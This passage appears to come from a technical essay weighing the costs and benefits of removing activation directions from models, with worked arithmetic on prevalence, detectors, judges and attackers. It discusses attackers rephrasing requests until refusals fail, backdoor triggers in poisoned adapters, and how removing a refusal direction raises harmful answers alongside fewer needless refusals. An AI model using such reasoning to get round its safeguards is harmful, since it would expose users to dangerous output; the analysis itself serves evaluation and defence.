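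Calibrating and applying the removal takes little compute compared with training. Sharma and colleagues ran all their experiments in minutes to hours per model on A40 GPUs. Huang nevertheless recommends reporting the compute for calibration and inference separately, because a vector that takes little compute to apply may have required much more to find the right layer and strength. In safety uses, attackers can also force recalibration of an unchanged model by finding requests that the old contrastive pairs don't cover.

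### How common the target is

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model complies with 20% of them. An edit that cuts this rate to 5% prevents 15 harmful answers. If it also lowers accuracy on the other 9,900 requests by one percentage point, it produces 99 more wrong answers.

The result is very different for invented objects. On LLaVA-1.5, Dastmalchi and colleagues reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 19.5% under beam search to 13.05%, which is 645 fewer faulty descriptions in 10,000. If removal spoiled 1% of the 8,050 descriptions that were already free of invented objects, it would spoil about 80.

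In general, let p be the share of requests of the targeted kind, b the share of those that the edit puts right, and c the share of all other requests that it spoils. The net gain per request is

pb − (1 − p)c

which is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c). With b = 0.15 and c = 0.01, as in the harmful-request example, the break-even point is 6.25%. At a prevalence of 1%, the edit would need to spoil fewer than 1 in 660 harmless answers to break even.

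Papers on harmful requests usually measure b on a dataset of only harmful requests and estimate c from exam accuracy. Neither test measures p, which depends on who uses the service. Exam accuracy is also an imperfect estimate of c, because a one-point drop on hard multiple-choice questions could mean much less damage to everyday requests, or more if removal harms long answers but not short ones.

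The slowdown can also be measured per answer improved. A 3% slowdown over 10,000 requests uses as much computing as 300 additional requests. That is 20 additional requests for each harmful answer prevented in the example, but less than half a request for each corrected picture description.

### When one harmful answer outweighs many spoiled ones

Few people would consider a harmful answer and a spoiled one equally bad, though the calculation so far weights them equally. Working instructions for a weapon could lead to deaths, whereas a user who gets a muddled recipe can ask again. In the example, the edit is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer does more good than spoiling 6.6 ordinary ones does harm. The edit easily meets that condition when it prevents instructions that could kill someone, but it may not when it prevents a rude joke.

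Preventing severe harm doesn't justify every edit, because the most dangerous requests may also be the rarest. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same edit prevents 0.15 harmful answers for every 100 answers it spoils. To justify the edit, preventing one harmful answer would have to matter as much as spoiling about 670 others, and a few of those may concern something important, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline.

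The argument from severity also assumes that the edit prevents the harm, but someone who is refused can try again. If the edit lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds from 20% to 5%, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls by only about a third, from 99% to 64%. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse every version of one request, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it and share it.

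Uncertainty about the loss in ordinary quality can matter as much as the loss itself. A 1,500-question test can leave a margin of error of one percentage point. Over 9,900 harmless requests, that is 99 answers, several times the 15 harmful answers at stake. A developer therefore needs much larger tests to measure ordinary quality when the target is rare than when it is common.

### Applying the edit only when needed

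A detector can spare most harmless requests. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and that the edit affects flagged requests just as it would affect any others of their kind:

| Policy | Harmful answers | Harmless answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20 | 0 |
| Edit every request | 5 | 99 |
| Edit flagged requests only | 6.5 | About 5 |

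The detector misses 10 harmful requests, and the unedited model answers 2 of them. The edited model answers 4.5 of the 90 that the detector catches. Compared with an always-on edit, gating reduces spoiled answers by 95% but adds 1.5 harmful answers. Gating the toxicity edit lowered both toxicity and perplexity relative to keeping it always on.

The table's 1% spoilage rate for the 495 flagged harmless requests is optimistic. A detector confuses harmless requests with harmful ones when their activations are similar, and the edit may damage those requests most. At a 10% rate, the edit would spoil about 50 of the 495 answers. In the worst case, all 99 spoiled answers belong to flagged requests, and the detector prevents none of the damage.

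How accurate a detector must be also depends on how common harmful requests are. Even at the rates above, 495 of the 585 flagged requests are harmless. Chatterjee and colleagues report a 98.5% chance that a triggered image has a higher SVD score than a clean one when there are two kinds of trigger, and a 94.2% chance when there are eight. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the triggered images would mean flagging 4% of the clean ones with two kinds of trigger and 17% with eight. Their algorithm filters every image, though, rather than using the scores to decide which ones to filter.

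Once a service has a detector, it could use simpler responses than removal, such as refusing flagged requests, passing them to a slower and more careful model, or asking the user what they want. Removal makes most sense when refusing would be wrong for most flagged requests and the edited model can still answer them well. A detector may also require training, which makes the method less appealing, and it gives attackers a second target.

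A detector helps less in reliability uses than in safety uses. In the image-description example, using a detector to apply the edit only where it is needed could prevent at most 80 spoiled descriptions, and each faulty description the detector missed would reduce the edit's benefit of 645 descriptions.

### Opponents, judges and worst cases

A success rate against fixed attacks is provisional because attackers adapt to an edit. They don't always succeed. Fu and Gao trained an adapter with five triggers that led to five different outputs. Its attacks worked 62.9% of the time before the edit, and removing one direction still stopped all of them. But this shows only that one particular attempt failed. Ordinary pictures don't change in response to an edit, so an average over them directly estimates what users will experience.

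Results are also harder for developers to check in safety uses than in reliability uses. When a fifth of picture descriptions contain an error, mistakes in matching object words to the picture's labels matter little, but measuring rare harm requires a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, it raises about 200 false alarms in 10,000 answers that include 20 harmful ones. A fall from 20 harmful answers to 5 would be hard to detect among them. Developers can avoid this problem by testing only on harmful requests, but such tests don't represent real traffic.

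Averages suit reliability uses because each corrected description helps someone, regardless of the others. In a safety use, however, an attacker may need only one success. An edit that lowers the average attack success rate from 20% to 5% could still leave one phrasing that always works, and it would not protect against an attacker determined enough to find that phrasing. A developer therefore needs to know the average, the success rate of the best attack found, and how much effort went into finding it.

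### Cases that don't fit the division

Removing a direction to reduce needless refusals can also make a model answer more harmful requests. Suppose that, of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 200 are harmless but sound alarming. At the rates that Wang, Hu and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B, removing the adjusted refusal direction would produce about 102 more answers to the alarming but harmless requests and 4 more to the harmful ones. A half-percentage-point loss of accuracy on the remaining 9,700 would spoil about 49 answers. The edit is a net benefit unless one extra harmful answer is worse than losing about 13 ordinary ones. These numbers overstate the benefit, because the alarming requests came from a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse. A service for security professionals might see many such requests, while a recipe service would see few.

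Toxic text counts as a safety problem, but it is often an ordinary error that nobody is trying to cause, as when a model completes an innocent sentence with an insult. If such errors are frequent, as they might be in a model without safety training, removal can target them without users trying to defeat it, much as it does with invented objects. Preventing toxic text with the same edit is much harder in a service where users compete to make the model swear.

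Hidden triggers are an extreme safety case if the filter has to run on every input. If a trigger appears once in 10,000 images, a filter that lowers accuracy by 1.24 points causes about 124 additional errors for each attack it stops. That trade-off could still be acceptable for a system that controls access to a building. For downloaded adapters, the relevant rate is the share that are poisoned. If one in 100 is poisoned, cleaning all of them risks damaging 99 useful ones, so Fu and Gao's advice to screen them first makes sense.

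Invented objects in medical scans are a reliability problem that can also affect safety. No attacker plants them, and a specialist can often check them, but a single invented tumour could lead to an operation. The average number of errors and the average loss are poor guides here, because an edit that removes ten invented findings and hides one real tumour may be worse than no edit. A hospital would have to weigh each kind of error separately, on its own scans, before deciding whether the removal was worthwhile.
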